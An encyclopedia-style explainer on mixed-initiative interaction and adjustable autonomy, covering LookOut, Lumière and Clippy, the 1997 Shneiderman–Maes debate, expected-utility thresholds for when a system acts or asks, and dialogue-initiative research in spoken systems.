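# Mixed-initiative interaction and user-adjustable autonomy

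## What it means to share initiative with a machine

In mixed-initiative interaction, either the person or the computer may start an action, ask a question or take over part of a task. The related idea of user-adjustable autonomy lets the person set how much the system does unprompted, for instance by choosing a mode, moving a slider or writing a rule about what it may do. Researchers worked on both ideas in tutoring programs, office software and robots long before chatbots could edit files or send messages, and much of the vocabulary comes from that earlier work.

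### One email, three beginnings

In an ordinary mail program, a user who receives a meeting proposal has to open the calendar, find the day, and enter the times and a subject. LookOut, a late-1990s addition to Microsoft Outlook, took over some of that work. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, describes how LookOut parsed the message on the screen, guessed the date and time the sender meant, opened the calendar, and filled in an appointment for the user to correct and save. LookOut interpreted dates relative to the day the message was written, so "tomorrow" in yesterday's email meant today. When the text gave no definite time, it opened the most relevant day, week, or month and left the rest to the user.

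This job could begin in three ways. In manual mode, LookOut analysed the message and prepared the appointment only after the user clicked a small icon at the edge of the screen. Users could also have the program show a red check mark whenever it would have acted in one of its automated modes.

In those automated modes, the program could also make an offer. In one setting, an animated character asked aloud whether the user wanted an appointment and listened for a reply such as "sure" or "not now". If no reply came, it made an apologetic gesture and vanished.

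LookOut could also act without asking. When it estimated a high enough probability that the user wanted help, it prepared a calendar view or created a tentative appointment, then notified the user. It chose between waiting, asking and acting based on the probability that the user wanted the service and the benefits and drawbacks of each option.

All three routes produce much the same draft appointment, which the user can still change. They differ in who acted first and in how much of the work was done before the user could stop it.

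### Initiative and autonomy

Initiative is the power to decide what happens next in a shared task, by acting, asking or proposing. *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction* (Jiang and Arkin, 2015), a survey of teams of people and robots, starts from the dictionary definition, "power or opportunity to act or take charge before others do", and also lists narrower senses from research on dialogue, such as control over the flow of a conversation. When a user clicks an icon, she has the initiative. When an animated character asks her a question, the program takes the initiative, but she gets it back at once because she can accept, refuse or carry on reading.

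In mixed-initiative interaction, the person and the system can each take the initiative, and it passes between them. Researchers have never agreed on a stricter definition. As Jiang and Arkin report, James Allen of the University of Rochester stressed that each party does what it does best and that the parties negotiate their roles while they solve the problem. Horvitz stressed an "efficient, natural interleaving" of contributions that converge on a solution. Jiang and Arkin's own definition is stricter, counting initiative as mixed only if each side has the authority to seize it from the other. They complain that many robots described as mixed-initiative let the operator interrupt the robot but never let the robot interrupt the operator.

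They also divide a mission into setting the goal, planning and execution, and count how many of these phases both the person and the machine may control. This makes talk of partnership more precise. LookOut, for example, could begin filling in a form for a meeting, but people decided whether the meeting was worth having.

An autonomy level is how much a designer or user lets a system do without being asked and without approval. LookOut's modes were a simple set of such levels, and engineers have also drawn up numbered scales. Initiative (who starts the work) and autonomy (how much of it goes ahead without approval) can vary separately, but they are easily confused because they tend to rise together.

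When a user clicks LookOut's icon, checks the proposed time and saves the appointment, the program has little initiative because the user started the work, and little autonomy because the user approved the result.

In Kasbah, an electronic marketplace from the MIT Media Laboratory, a person started a program that then had wide latitude to act. Pattie Maes, who led the group behind it, describes it in *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997), the edited transcript of a public debate. An owner might tell a selling program to ask $12 for a second-hand CD, go no lower than $9, and hold out until the two months allowed for the sale were nearly over. The program then bargained with other people and programs on its own.

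Letizia, from the same laboratory, had the opposite combination. It watched which web pages a person read, looked ahead through the links on the current page, and pointed out anything that matched the person's interests. It made these suggestions without being asked, but it did no more than suggest.

In the remaining case, the system both initiates an action and carries it out. Jiang and Arkin cite a proposal that a robot should take control from an operator who is drowsy or dangerously inattentive, since waiting for that operator's approval would defeat the purpose.

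Someone who complains that an assistant "does too much by itself" may be tired of interruptions or worried about unapproved actions, and fixing one problem may not fix the other. A program that never initiates an interaction can still do serious damage once a user has told it to begin. The stakes can grow with autonomy, for example in scheduling. *Mixed-Initiative Negotiation* (Berry, Donneau-Golencer and colleagues, 2009) describes a time-management agent that negotiates with other people and their agents on its owner's behalf. The agent must work out when acting alone is "possible, preferred, or expedient" without losing the trust of either side. Once the agent has agreed to a time, somebody else may have planned around it, so correcting a mistake takes more than editing a calendar entry.

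### SCHOLAR and the tutoring programs of 1970

Jiang and Arkin trace the term "mixed-initiative" to Jaime Carbonell, who used it for SCHOLAR, a program that taught the geography of South America through conversation. The term appears in the title of his 1970 MIT doctoral thesis, *Mixed-initiative man-computer instructional dialogues*.

In the teaching software of the time, a teacher wrote "frames" in advance, each containing a passage of text, a question and the expected answers. The student could do little but respond, because a fixed script could not handle questions its author had not foreseen. Carbonell replaced the frames with a network of facts, concepts and procedures, from which a program could generate its own text, questions and answers. The program could also use the network to answer the student's questions, so this change in how it stored what it taught allowed either side to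 ask questions and lead the exchange.

### The 1997 debate

By the 1990s the dispute concerned everyday software. Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Maes debated direct manipulation versus interface agents at two conferences in early 1997.

Shneiderman coined "direct manipulation" in 1982 for interfaces in which people point at visible objects, every action is quick and reversible, and the display responds within about a tenth of a second. One of his examples plotted some 4,700 young offenders by age and by the number of days until officials decided on their treatment. The plot showed that many cases had exceeded the 25-day limit. It also showed odd lines of dots that his team at first mistook for a bug. Clicking on the dots revealed a group of young people from one county who had all been brought in on the same day on the same drug charge. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could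 program an agent to anticipate everything people notice at a glance.

His larger concern was responsibility. He argued that people who understand the display and can predict what their actions will do are willing to answer for their decisions. Human-like characters weaken this willingness because they mislead designers, make behaviour harder to predict and take away the user's sense of having done the job. He pointed to cockpits and nuclear control rooms, where operators who are unsure what an automatic system will do tend to turn it off, perhaps just when it could help.

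Maes used "software agent" for a program that is personalised to one user's habits, takes initiative, keeps running while the user does other things, and follows the user's interests as they change. She argued that people have to delegate once they have too much to keep track of, and that changes in computing had made this more likely. Twenty years earlier, users had put every file in its place themselves. Now they faced a constantly changing web that nobody had organised, the typical user had no training, and there was ever more to keep track of. Even if her car had a perfect interface for repairing the engine, she said, she would leave the repair to a mechanic. She accepted that she would learn less about cars, and she was willing to give up control over the details as long as the job came out more or less right. She had chosen applications where an error, such as suggesting a dull web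 page, does little harm, because she thought it would be very hard to make agents that are always right.

Maes and Shneiderman were closer than their billing implied. Maes called agents a complement to good interfaces and said that users must be able to understand an agent, control it and bypass it. Shneiderman conceded "half a point", accepting that adaptive processes could run below the surface, as engine control does in a car, provided that what the user sees stays predictable. Maes attributed part of the remaining disagreement to the users and data they worked with. Shneiderman worked with professionals and well-ordered data, while she worked with casual users and the web. Her explanation seems right, and it accounts for much of the difference.

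Shneiderman and Maes disagreed about responsibility. Shneiderman thought that talk of intelligent, autonomous agents teaches people to blame the computer when a programmer or an operator caused the failure. Maes agreed that people should answer for the agents they use, but thought agents raised no problem of responsibility that other software did not. An accident during their second debate fit Shneiderman's argument. A colleague borrowed his autofocus camera to photograph the event without knowing that only a narrow central area set the focus, and almost all the pictures were unusable. Shneiderman blamed himself for not explaining this, the colleague for pressing the button, and perhaps the manufacturer for the poor feedback.

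Neither speaker offered a measured comparison of the two approaches on the same task.

### Allen's levels

Horvitz built LookOut partly as an answer to this debate, adding automation to a program that people already operated by hand. In 1999 the magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems* published three essays on the subject as Allen, Horvitz and colleagues, *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*. Marti Hearst's introduction begins with the debates. Artificial intelligence models human thinking so that computers can act intelligently, while the study of human–computer interaction designs interfaces so that people can. Hearst proposed that mixed-initiative interaction might be the missing link between the two fields. Horvitz's essay, *Uncertainty, Action, and Interaction*, describes both camps without favoring either. Curry Guinn of Duke University discussed the difficulty of evaluating such systems.

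Allen's essay sorted mixed initiative into levels. Ramakrishnan, Capra and Pérez-Quiñones (2002), in *Mixed-Initiative Interaction = Mixed Computation*, explain three of them, mostly with the help of an automated pizza line:

- **Unsolicited reporting.** One party supplies information out of turn. The system asks what size of pizza the caller wants, and the caller says that he would like sausage. The system records the topping, asks about the size again and later leaves out its question about toppings.
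- **Subdialogue.** One party opens a short exchange inside the main one, as when the system has not understood an answer and asks for clarification.
- **Negotiated initiative.** The parties settle between themselves who will lead. The example here is a married couple who both come home with news, and one asks the other who should go first.

Given the meeting email, an assistant at the first level might mention that the proposed time clashes with another appointment. At the second, it might ask which Thursday the sender means. At the third, it would ask who should handle the reply. The steps are larger than they look, because a system can report a clash without modeling the user's plans, but negotiating who leads requires some estimate of what the user and the system are each good at.

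Ramakrishnan and colleagues add a condition, from earlier work by Novick and Sutton, that the move out of turn must be unanticipated, so taking turns in a prearranged order does not count. Ferguson and Allen (2005) later set a stricter standard in *Mixed-Initiative Dialogue Systems for Collaborative Problem-Solving*, reserving "true" mixed-initiative dialogue for systems in which either the user or the system can supply the goals. LookOut does not meet that standard, because it guessed at goals the user might already have.

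### Who changes the level

Autonomy levels need not stay fixed, and two similar words mark who moves them. Adaptable automation is automation whose level the user changes. Adaptive automation changes its own level in response to events, workload or performance. Choosing LookOut's manual mode is a case of the former, and the robot that takes over from a drowsy operator is a case of the latter. (Maes's "adaptive" agents are something else again: they adjust to a person's interests, whatever their level of autonomy.)

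Many systems combine mixed-initiative interaction with user-adjustable autonomy. In LookOut, the user picked a mode, which limited what the program could do. Within an automated mode, the program used its estimates for each message to decide whether to do nothing, ask a question or act.

An adaptable system depends on the user to notice when the level of autonomy no longer suits the task, while an adaptive one has to detect the right moment for a change itself. Jiang and Arkin separate reactive designs, in which a sensor or an alarm triggers the takeover, from deliberative ones, which first weigh its benefits and drawbacks using a model of the operator and the task. Reactive designs are faster, but they miss situations that no sensor detects. Every change of control is also a handoff that can go wrong, as handoffs between people do. Jiang and Arkin cite a patient in Florida who had the wrong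 leg amputated after medical staff miscommunicated.

Three questions follow from all this, and researchers are still at work on each of them.

Horvitz answered the question of when a system should act, but only for one narrow service, where a wrong guess opened an unwanted calendar window. The question is open again now that systems generate text and carry out long tasks. *Knowing Isn't Understanding* (2026) argues that designers of proactive generative agents need a better account of both what users do not know and how helpful initiative works among people.

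LookOut users set the system's latitude by choosing among a few modes for a single job, and Kasbah users set it with an asking price, a minimum price and a deadline. A program that can edit files, send messages and run code gives its user far more to specify, and most people will not want to specify it all.

It is unclear whether users set that latitude well. Maes chose the applications for her agents, so she could limit them to tasks where mistakes did little harm. Users of an adjustable system make that choice themselves, sometimes in a hurry, and may not know how often the system errs. Shneiderman closed the 1997 debate by asking for studies of real users doing real tasks. He had interfaces in mind, but the settings people choose need such studies just as much.

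## When a system should act, ask or stay silent

Horvitz gave LookOut a short calculation for choosing whether to wait, ask or act, and researchers building language-model agents still use versions of it.

### From an email to a probability

LookOut first estimated the probability that the user would want her calendar for the message on the screen. It searched the text for a date and time only if that estimate justified the search or she clicked the icon.

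LookOut based the estimate on the words in a message's header, subject line and body. Horvitz and his colleagues trained a support vector machine, a classifier that learns to separate two kinds of example, on about 1,000 messages, half of which called for the calendar. LookOut then kept learning from its user's mail. If she opened the calendar within a set time of reading a message, the program stored that message as a new example of mail that calls for scheduling. She could decide when the program retrained.

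The mode the user had chosen determined what LookOut could do with the estimate. In manual mode, she could rest the cursor on the icon to see what LookOut would propose before she clicked. In the basic automated mode, LookOut opened Outlook's own windows, filled in the fields and asked any questions in ordinary dialog boxes. A separate "social-agent" mode used a talking character and let her make an appointment without touching the mouse or keyboard.

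### Twelve principles

Horvitz used LookOut to illustrate twelve principles for combining automation with hands-on control. One is that automation is justified only if it gives people something clearly better than they could manage by hand. Four others concern when a system should step in. It should allow for uncertainty about the user's goal, time its services to suit the user's attention, weigh the expected benefits and drawbacks of acting, and ask a question when the answer would settle an important doubt.

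Another four limit the damage when that decision is wrong. Users should be able to start and stop the service quickly and dismiss unwanted offers easily, the system should attempt less when it has less information, and people should be able to finish or correct what it produces. The last three concern behaviour over time. The system should show ordinary courtesy, remember recent exchanges so that the user can refer back to them, and keep learning.

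The principles about damage also change the numbers in the calculation. When LookOut guessed a time wrongly, it still took the user near the right part of the calendar. Because such a mistake does little harm, the system is justified in acting on weaker evidence.

### The threshold for acting

Write *p* for the probability that the user has the goal in question, which for LookOut meant wanting the calendar. Horvitz scores each outcome from 0 to 1 and calls the score its utility. The expected utility of an option is the average of its two possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is:

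Acting: *p* · u(act, goal) + (1 − *p*) · u(act, no goal)

Doing nothing: *p* · u(nothing, goal) + (1 − *p*) · u(nothing, no goal)

Acting pays when its expected utility is the higher of the two. To find the point where they are equal, let *B* be the benefit of acting when the user wants the service, u(act, goal) − u(nothing, goal). Let *H* be the harm of acting when she does not, u(nothing, no goal) − u(act, no goal). The two expressions are equal when *p* · *B* = (1 − *p*) · *H*, which gives the threshold

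*p*\* = *H* / (*H* + *B*)

The system should act above *p*\* and leave the user alone below it. If an unwanted action does as much harm as a wanted one does good, the threshold is 0.5. If it does nine times as much harm, the threshold is 0.9. The threshold depends only on the ratio of *H* to *B*, so shifting or rescaling all the utilities doesn't change it.

### Asking as a third option

A question has two outcomes of its own. If the user does want the service, asking is usually a little worse than simply providing it, because she has to reply first. If she does not want it, a question usually bothers her less than an unwanted action. The following values are illustrative and do not come from LookOut:

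| Option | User has the goal | User does not | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.8*p* |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 + 0.1*p* |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1 | 1 − 0.6*p* |

Staying silent and asking are equally good when 1 − 0.6*p* = 0.7 + 0.1*p*, so *p* = 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Asking and acting are equally good when 0.7 + 0.1*p* = 0.2 + 0.8*p*, so *p* = 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. The system therefore stays silent below 0.43, asks between 0.43 and 0.71, and acts above 0.71. If it couldn't ask, it would switch from silence to action at about 0.57, where neither choice is very good.

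Suppose a wrong action is much worse, with a value of −2 instead of 0.2, perhaps because the program sends an invitation to a client instead of opening a draft. The expected utility of acting is then −2 + 3*p*, and acting becomes better than asking only when *p* exceeds 2.7/2.9, or about 0.93. The system should still start asking at 0.43, because the values of asking and staying silent have not changed. The range in which it should ask is therefore wider when a wrong action does more harm.

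Questions can also burden the user too much to be worth asking. If the burden of each question rose by slightly more than 0.1 in this example, asking would not be the best option at any probability, and the system would again have a single threshold at 0.57.

### What an interruption costs

The utilities depend on the user's situation. Horvitz notes that an unwanted calendar window does more harm when the user is deep in another task, which raises the threshold for acting. On a larger screen the window covers less of her work, so the threshold falls. If she is in a hurry, withholding help she wants does more harm. In the example above, lowering the value of withholding wanted help from 0.4 to 0 makes the system start asking at a probability of about 0.27 instead of 0.43.

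Timing matters too, because an offer that is welcome after someone has read a message is a nuisance while she is still reading it. Horvitz's team had LookOut record how long several people spent on a message before they called up the scheduling service by hand. The delay increased with message length along an S-shaped curve, which rises steeply in the middle and flattens at both ends. LookOut used a default version of this curve to decide how long to wait before making an offer. It could also fit a curve to the user's habits or wait for a fixed time that she chose.

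When the character asked a question, the time it stayed on the screen depended on the probability that the user wanted the service. If it detected sounds such as "hmmm", it waited longer.

Horvitz's basic formula leaves out part of the value of waiting. It gives "do nothing" a single score for each state of the user, but a system that stays silent for ten seconds also gains information, because the user may open the calendar herself or close the message. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) include this information in the value of silence in *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of systems that offer unrequested help. Their model covers a series of decisions, and it reduces to a few fixed thresholds only in the special case of a single step. They also distinguish "assisting", their term for offering information or a draft that the user can reject, from acting on the outside world. LookOut's tentative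 appointment is closer to assisting.

### Lumière and the Office Assistant

Lumière, a Microsoft Research project that began in 1993, had already shown that the harm from bad advice goes beyond the time it takes to dismiss it. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 2013), a 1998 conference paper that went online in 2013, describes experiments in which people worked on tasks in the spreadsheet program Excel. The researchers told them that an experimental help system would track their activity and occasionally offer advice. The advice came from human experts in another room, who could see the person's screen but did not know what the tasks were.

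The experts could often work out what someone was trying to do, but seldom with much certainty. When they guessed wrong, people tended to take the advice seriously and try the features it described. The experts took this as a sign that they had guessed correctly and gave more advice in the same direction. With practice, the experts became more cautious. They gave less advice, broke it into small steps and began it with conditions such as "if you are trying to do x".

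The researchers built what they had learned into a prototype for Excel. It used a Bayesian network, a model that uses probabilities to link hidden causes (such as needing help) to visible signs. The signs included searching through several menus, pausing after a burst of activity, and undoing an action just taken. The model covered about 40 kinds of problem and estimated separately what help the user needed and whether she would welcome it at that moment.

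The Lumiere prototype opened a small window offering help when the probability that the user would welcome it passed a threshold the user had set. Horvitz's *Lumiere Project*, an account on his own website, describes a slider in the window that users could move towards "bother me less" or "bother me more". The window did not interrupt typing, and it closed with an apology if the user ignored it. The prototype did not repeat the offer until its estimate of the most likely topics had changed.

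Microsoft shipped a descendant of this work in January 1997 as the Office Assistant, whose default character was a cartoon paperclip. It covered many more topics than the prototype, with models of up to thousands of user goals in each program, but Horvitz and Breese's paper lists what the team left out. The Assistant kept no record of the user's skill and used only a few simple, recent actions. If the user typed a question, it ignored what she had just done. It also dropped the calculation of when to offer help, so the Bayesian part responded only when she asked.

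According to Horvitz's website, the paperclip appeared unprompted with tips because the Office team had added a separate, fairly simple set of rules. Horvitz and his colleagues worried that this would distract people, and hoped that later versions would return to their probabilistic approach and unobtrusive windows. Salon (1997) had already reported that Horvitz played down how intelligent the Assistant was. When a user typed a question, the Assistant used keywords to estimate what they might be asking about.

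Steven Sinofsky, then on the Office team, writes in Hardcore Software's *042. Clippy, The F\*cking Clown* that deciding when the Office Assistant should appear was the hardest part, and that the artificial intelligence of the time was not good enough for programs with so many commands. He calls one rule "the mistake". When someone opened a new document in Word, typed "Dear" and a name, and pressed return, the Assistant said that they seemed to be writing a letter and offered to help. Accepting led to a complicated series of screens full of options that most people never used.

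The Office rule that offered help when a user typed "Dear" was probably right about the task, since someone who types that is very likely writing a letter. But the expected utility of offering help depends on the probability that the user wants it, which is much lower. LookOut's classifier came closer to estimating this, because it predicted whether the user would want the calendar, not just whether the message mentioned a meeting. Lumière estimated the user's task and wish for help separately, whereas the Office rule treated them as one, and its offer arrived just as the user had begun to write.

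Sinofsky objects to the suggestion that the Assistant failed because Microsoft used too little of the researchers' technology, and he writes that it was as much their work as his team's. The history cannot settle the argument, because Microsoft never shipped the full Lumière approach and the Assistant had other problems besides timing. The team had also made the character deliver routine messages, such as the question about saving a file. Luke Swartz interviewed Word users and ran an experiment with different characters for his Stanford thesis, *Why People Hate the Paperclip*. He reports that an assistant's label, appearance and manners all affected how people responded to it. The Harvard Crimson's *What Not to Do With a Paper Clip* quotes him calling the paperclip "almost a textbook case of what not to do".

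*More about learning from the past*, a later blog post from Microsoft's Office team, acknowledges that reviewers disliked the Assistant almost universally but adds that fond letters about it were still arriving. Microsoft switched the Assistant off by default in 2001 (Fortune, 2016).

### Where the utilities come from

The calculation is only as good as the scores people supply. LookOut came with default utilities, which users could replace with their own, though few people could say whether an unwanted calendar window rates 0.2 or 0.4. Users could also skip the utilities and set the two thresholds for asking and acting directly. Horvitz points out that a threshold set this way still implies a judgement about how harmful mistakes are. By the formula above, someone who lets a program act only when it is 90 per cent sure, with silence as the alternative, has implied that a wrong action does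 nine times as much harm as a right one does good, though she may never have thought of it that way.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has language models do more of this work. Before asking a question, the agent simulates the possible answers and estimates how good its final choice would be after each one. It subtracts the value of choosing immediately and a fixed penalty for taking the user's time, and asks only if the result is positive. With the illustrative figures above and *p* at 0.57, the best choice without asking has a value of about 0.66, and a reliable answer would raise that to 1. The agent should therefore ask if the penalty is less than about 0.34.

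The researchers compared this method with several others, including one that kept asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. They tested guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping, and varied the penalty for asking a question. Their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. They describe it as parameter-free, but although it has no threshold to tune, it still needs values for the stakes. The experimenters chose these themselves, giving 10 points for a correct diagnosis and 1 for a correctly guessed animal, and setting the penalty for each question. In ordinary use, nobody gives the agent these values.

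One way around this is to let a model estimate them. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses a language model to score each candidate action against several guesses about what the user intends. It also accounts for the useful correction that a wrong action can prompt, which Horvitz's table leaves out. The agent may learn as much from a bad draft as from a question, provided that the user can easily fix the draft. This approach still relies on a model to propose the action, guess the intention and grade the result, and a mistaken idea of what the user wants could affect all three.

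### When the probabilities are wrong

The thresholds depend on calibrated probabilities, meaning that the user should have wanted the calendar for about three quarters of the messages LookOut rated at 0.75. Horvitz gives no figures on this, and the way he trained the classifier gives some reason to doubt it.

Half of the training messages called for scheduling, which is far more than in most people's mail. If the true figure in a particular inbox is one in ten, a message that a classifier rates at 0.75 by assuming an even mix should get only about 0.25. With the illustrative utilities, the program would open the calendar, for an expected value of 0.4, although leaving the user alone would be worth 0.85. Horvitz does not mention correcting for this, but learning from the owner's mail should have made the estimates more accurate over time.

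In the Lumière experiments, the experts took a person's response to their advice as proof that they had understood her goal, when the advice itself had caused the response. A program that learns from accepted offers can make the same mistake. Some inline completion tools now learn this way to decide which suggestions to display.

To decide whether to act or ask, language-model agents often rely on the model's own rating of its uncertainty. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) instructs a model to rate how incomplete a request is, from 0 for a request with exactly one correct solution to 1 for one that lacks critical details. If the rating reaches a fixed threshold, the model must ask for clarification. This rule is simple to apply, but the rating measures only uncertainty, so the agent treats a missing detail in a restaurant search the same as one in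 a bank transfer unless someone adjusts the threshold for each task.

An accurate estimate of uncertainty may not show whether a question would help. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes cases in which the user's possible preferences lead to different choices from cases in which one choice satisfies them all. If a user might prefer mornings or might prefer the start of the week, Monday at nine suits both and there is no need to ask. If no option meets her requirements, asking about her preferences will not help, and the agent should propose the smallest change to the request that she would permit. Li and colleagues report that language-model agents can recognise uncertainty and still choose the wrong next step.

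The user may also not know the answer. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) separates doubt about what the user wants, which only the user can resolve, from doubt about outside facts, which the agent should check with its tools. LookOut could ask its user whether she wanted an appointment, but asking her whether the other person was free would often have wasted her time.

### What the user can do about it

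When LookOut guessed wrong, users could dismiss its offer with a word or by closing the message, click the icon if it had missed something, raise a threshold, or go back to manual mode. An optional red check mark in manual mode let them see how often the program was right before they allowed it to open anything.

If a program overstates every probability but still ranks situations correctly, users can correct it by raising the threshold with a single control such as Lumière's slider. If it rates the wrong moments highly, moving the slider only changes how many good and bad offers appear. Users are also likely to notice unwanted help sooner than missing help, so they may keep adjusting the slider to reduce the number of offers. People could stop the Office Assistant's interruptions by switching it off in its settings.

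A user can correct a draft appointment later but cannot take back a message that has already been sent. Assigning a greater harm to sending a message wrongly makes an agent more careful, but a high enough probability that the user wants it sent can still outweigh any finite harm. Tang and colleagues therefore treat permission as a limit on which actions the agent may consider at all, instead of as another factor in the calculation. Their model keeps a record of what the user has authorised, and only verified consent can change that record. Even an agent that is 99 per cent sure its user wants an invitation sent must have her permission to send it.

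## Who leads the conversation: dialogue systems before language models

LookOut showed its draft on a screen, where the user could check and correct it. Telephone callers have only the conversation, so they and the system have to settle who leads as they talk. Researchers who built telephone systems in the 1990s therefore needed a way to tell who was leading at any moment.

### Rules for finding who has control

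Steve Whittaker and Phil Stenton proposed such a method in 1988, after studying conversations between people. Walker and Whittaker (1990), in *Mixed Initiative in Dialogue*, applied it to 1,862 turns of recorded talk. They sorted utterances into four types, and the type decides who controls the conversation at that point:

- An assertion gives control to the speaker, unless it answers a question.
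- A command gives control to the speaker, even when it is as indirect as a suggestion.
- A question gives control to the speaker, unless it responds to a question or a command.
- A prompt, such as "yeah" or "okay", gives control to the hearer, because the speaker has passed up the chance to add anything.

By these rules, someone who answers ten questions in a row may do most of the talking without ever having control.

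Control of the conversation changed hands in three ways. The person who had it could give it up with a prompt, or signal that they had finished by repeating or summarizing what they had said. Otherwise, the other person had to interrupt to take control.

The balance of control depended on the kind of conversation. Experts controlled 60 per cent of turns on a radio phone-in about money and 51 per cent on a software help line. When an instructor told an apprentice how to assemble a plastic water pump, the instructor controlled 91 per cent. Apprentices made 73 per cent of the interruptions in the pump conversations, often because a part did not fit or they needed more time. Clients made 29 per cent of the interruptions in the advice calls.

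Walker and Whittaker explain the interruptions by what people need to work together. Listeners are expected to interrupt when they think a statement is false or ambiguous, or when they see an obstacle to the plan, so people take silence as agreement. A program that cannot interrupt may therefore seem to accept a plan it cannot check.

### Task initiative and dialogue initiative

When two people plan together, a single measure of control misses the difference between objecting to a plan and proposing a new one. In *Tracking Initiative in Collaborative Dialogue Interactions* (1997), Chu-Carroll and Brown of Bell Laboratories give the example of a student who wants to take a language-processing course as her seminar and asks who teaches it. If the adviser names the teacher, the student keeps the lead. If the adviser replies that the student lacks a prerequisite, the adviser takes the lead. The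 adviser could also go on to recommend a different course. The control rules treat the last two replies alike, although only the recommendation offers a new plan.

Chu-Carroll and Brown separate two kinds of initiative. A person has the task initiative when she directs how the task should be done by proposing actions. She has the dialogue initiative when she leads the conversation to establish something both sides need to agree on, such as a fact or whether a proposal would work. A person who proposes an action also takes the dialogue initiative, but she can take the dialogue initiative and leave the plan to someone else.

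The following invented call to a travel agent shows the difference.

| What happens | Control rules | Dialogue initiative | Task initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The caller says she wants to fly to Lisbon on Friday morning | Caller | Caller | Caller |
| 2. The agent asks which airport she will leave from | Agent | Agent | Caller |
| 3. She answers that it is Manchester | Agent | Agent | Caller |
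| 4. The agent tells her that Friday morning is full | Agent | Agent | Caller |
| 5. She says "I see" | Agent | Agent | Caller |
| 6. The agent suggests Thursday evening | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| 7. She prefers Saturday and tells the agent to book it | Caller | Caller | Caller |

The agent controls the conversation from step 2 to step 6, but it follows the caller's plan until it suggests another day. If a booking system could get no further than step 4, the caller would have to find the alternative herself.

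Chu-Carroll and Brown labelled 1,042 turns from conversations in which one participant played a rail manager and the other a planning system. In about a quarter of the turns, one participant held the task initiative while the other held the dialogue initiative. In almost all of these, the manager held the task initiative. The labels are open to dispute. When three people independently labelled a sample, their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.69 for dialogue initiative and 0.57 for task initiative. Researchers usually require at least 0.67 for even tentative conclusions. Chu-Carroll and Brown attribute the low figure for task initiative partly to how rarely the system held it, which makes the statistic unreliable.

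They also wrote a program to predict who would lead next from eight kinds of cue: an explicit request such as "any suggestions?", silence at the end of a turn, an utterance that adds nothing new, a question, a reply that fulfils an earlier request, an invalid proposal, an ambiguous proposal, and a proposal worse than an available alternative. The program kept a score for each participant and each kind of initiative, adjusted the scores after every turn according to the cues, and predicted that the person with the higher score would lead. It learned from the labelled conversations how much weight to give each cue.

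Predicting that the lead would stay with whoever held it was correct for dialogue initiative in 74.9 per cent of turns, and using the cues raised this to 87.8 per cent. For task initiative, the same prediction was already correct in 96.8 per cent of turns, and the cues raised this to 99.1 per cent. The program did worst where a person would have had to judge the plan, missing 6 of the 11 changes in task initiative caused by a flawed or ambiguous proposal.

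### Three designs for a spoken system

Designers of telephone systems used a simpler definition, which depended on the question the system asked and on the answers its speech recogniser would accept. A recogniser of the time worked from a grammar, a list of the words and phrases it could expect at that point in the call. Singh, Litman and colleagues (2011), in *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning*, a 2002 journal article that went online in 2011, set out the combinations for NJFun, a telephone guide to things to do in New Jersey:

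| | Open question, such as "How may I help you?" | Specific question, such as one asking for a town |
|---|---|---|
| The recogniser accepts only the item requested | Makes no sense | System-led |
| The recogniser also accepts other details | User-led | Mixed |

In the mixed design, the system asks for the town, but a caller who adds "in the morning" also answers the next question. This is a modest form of mixed initiative, close to the "unsolicited reporting" that Ramakrishnan and colleagues place at the basic level.

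### Filling in a form by telephone

VoiceXML, a markup language for telephone services, made this design available to ordinary developers. In its specification, W3C, the consortium that sets web standards, gives two versions of a weather service. The directed version asks for the state and then for the city, and accepts nothing else in the meantime. The mixed-initiative version has the same two blanks, or slots, but it adds a grammar for the whole form, which can match a city, a state or both. A call to it goes like this:

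1. The program asks for what city and state the caller would like the weather.
2. The caller says only "California". The program fills the state slot and leaves the city slot empty.
3. The program goes back through the form, finds the first empty slot and asks which city in California she means.
4. She says "San Francisco". Both slots are now full, so the program asks whether she wants to hear the weather for San Francisco, California. For this question it accepts only yes or no.
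5. If she says yes, it sends the city and state to the weather service. If she says no, it empties both slots and starts again with the open question.

The program repeatedly selects the first unfilled item, collects a reply and processes it. A caller who gives both details at once skips step 3, because nothing is missing. If a caller says nothing twice in a row at the opening question, the program drops that question and asks for the state and city one at a time.

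A developer can also write rules for particular answers. In W3C's example, the form fills in California when a caller says just "Los Angeles". A regular caller can finish in two words by interrupting the opening question with "LA" and the confirmation with "yes", though no caller can interrupt the advertisements.

Callers can also change the subject. If a document contains a hotel form and a car-rental form, and both grammars are active, a caller asked about a hotel can reply with details of the car she wants, and the program moves to the car form. But the developer fixes the available plans in advance, so the program cannot suggest a better day, as in step 6 of the travel call, unless he has written a rule for it.

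### Why recognition errors favoured the system's lead

The open designs are more appealing, and they are quicker for people who know what to say. But they made speech recognition harder, because the more things a caller might say, the more of them sound alike. *A Robust System for Natural Spoken Dialogue* describes a train-routing program from the mid-1990s that let people speak freely. In one conversation printed in the paper, the recogniser got 29.5 per cent of the words wrong. Its output for a request to go "via Cincinnati" ended in "D S X any", and "Milwaukee" came out as "O O's".

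A specific question shortens the list and tells the caller what to say, but a series of such questions is tedious. *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*, a journal article from 2000 (Walker, 2011), gives examples for ELVIS, an email system used by telephone. In these examples, a caller needs four utterances to reach a message from Kim when the system leads, and two when she can ask for her messages from Kim.

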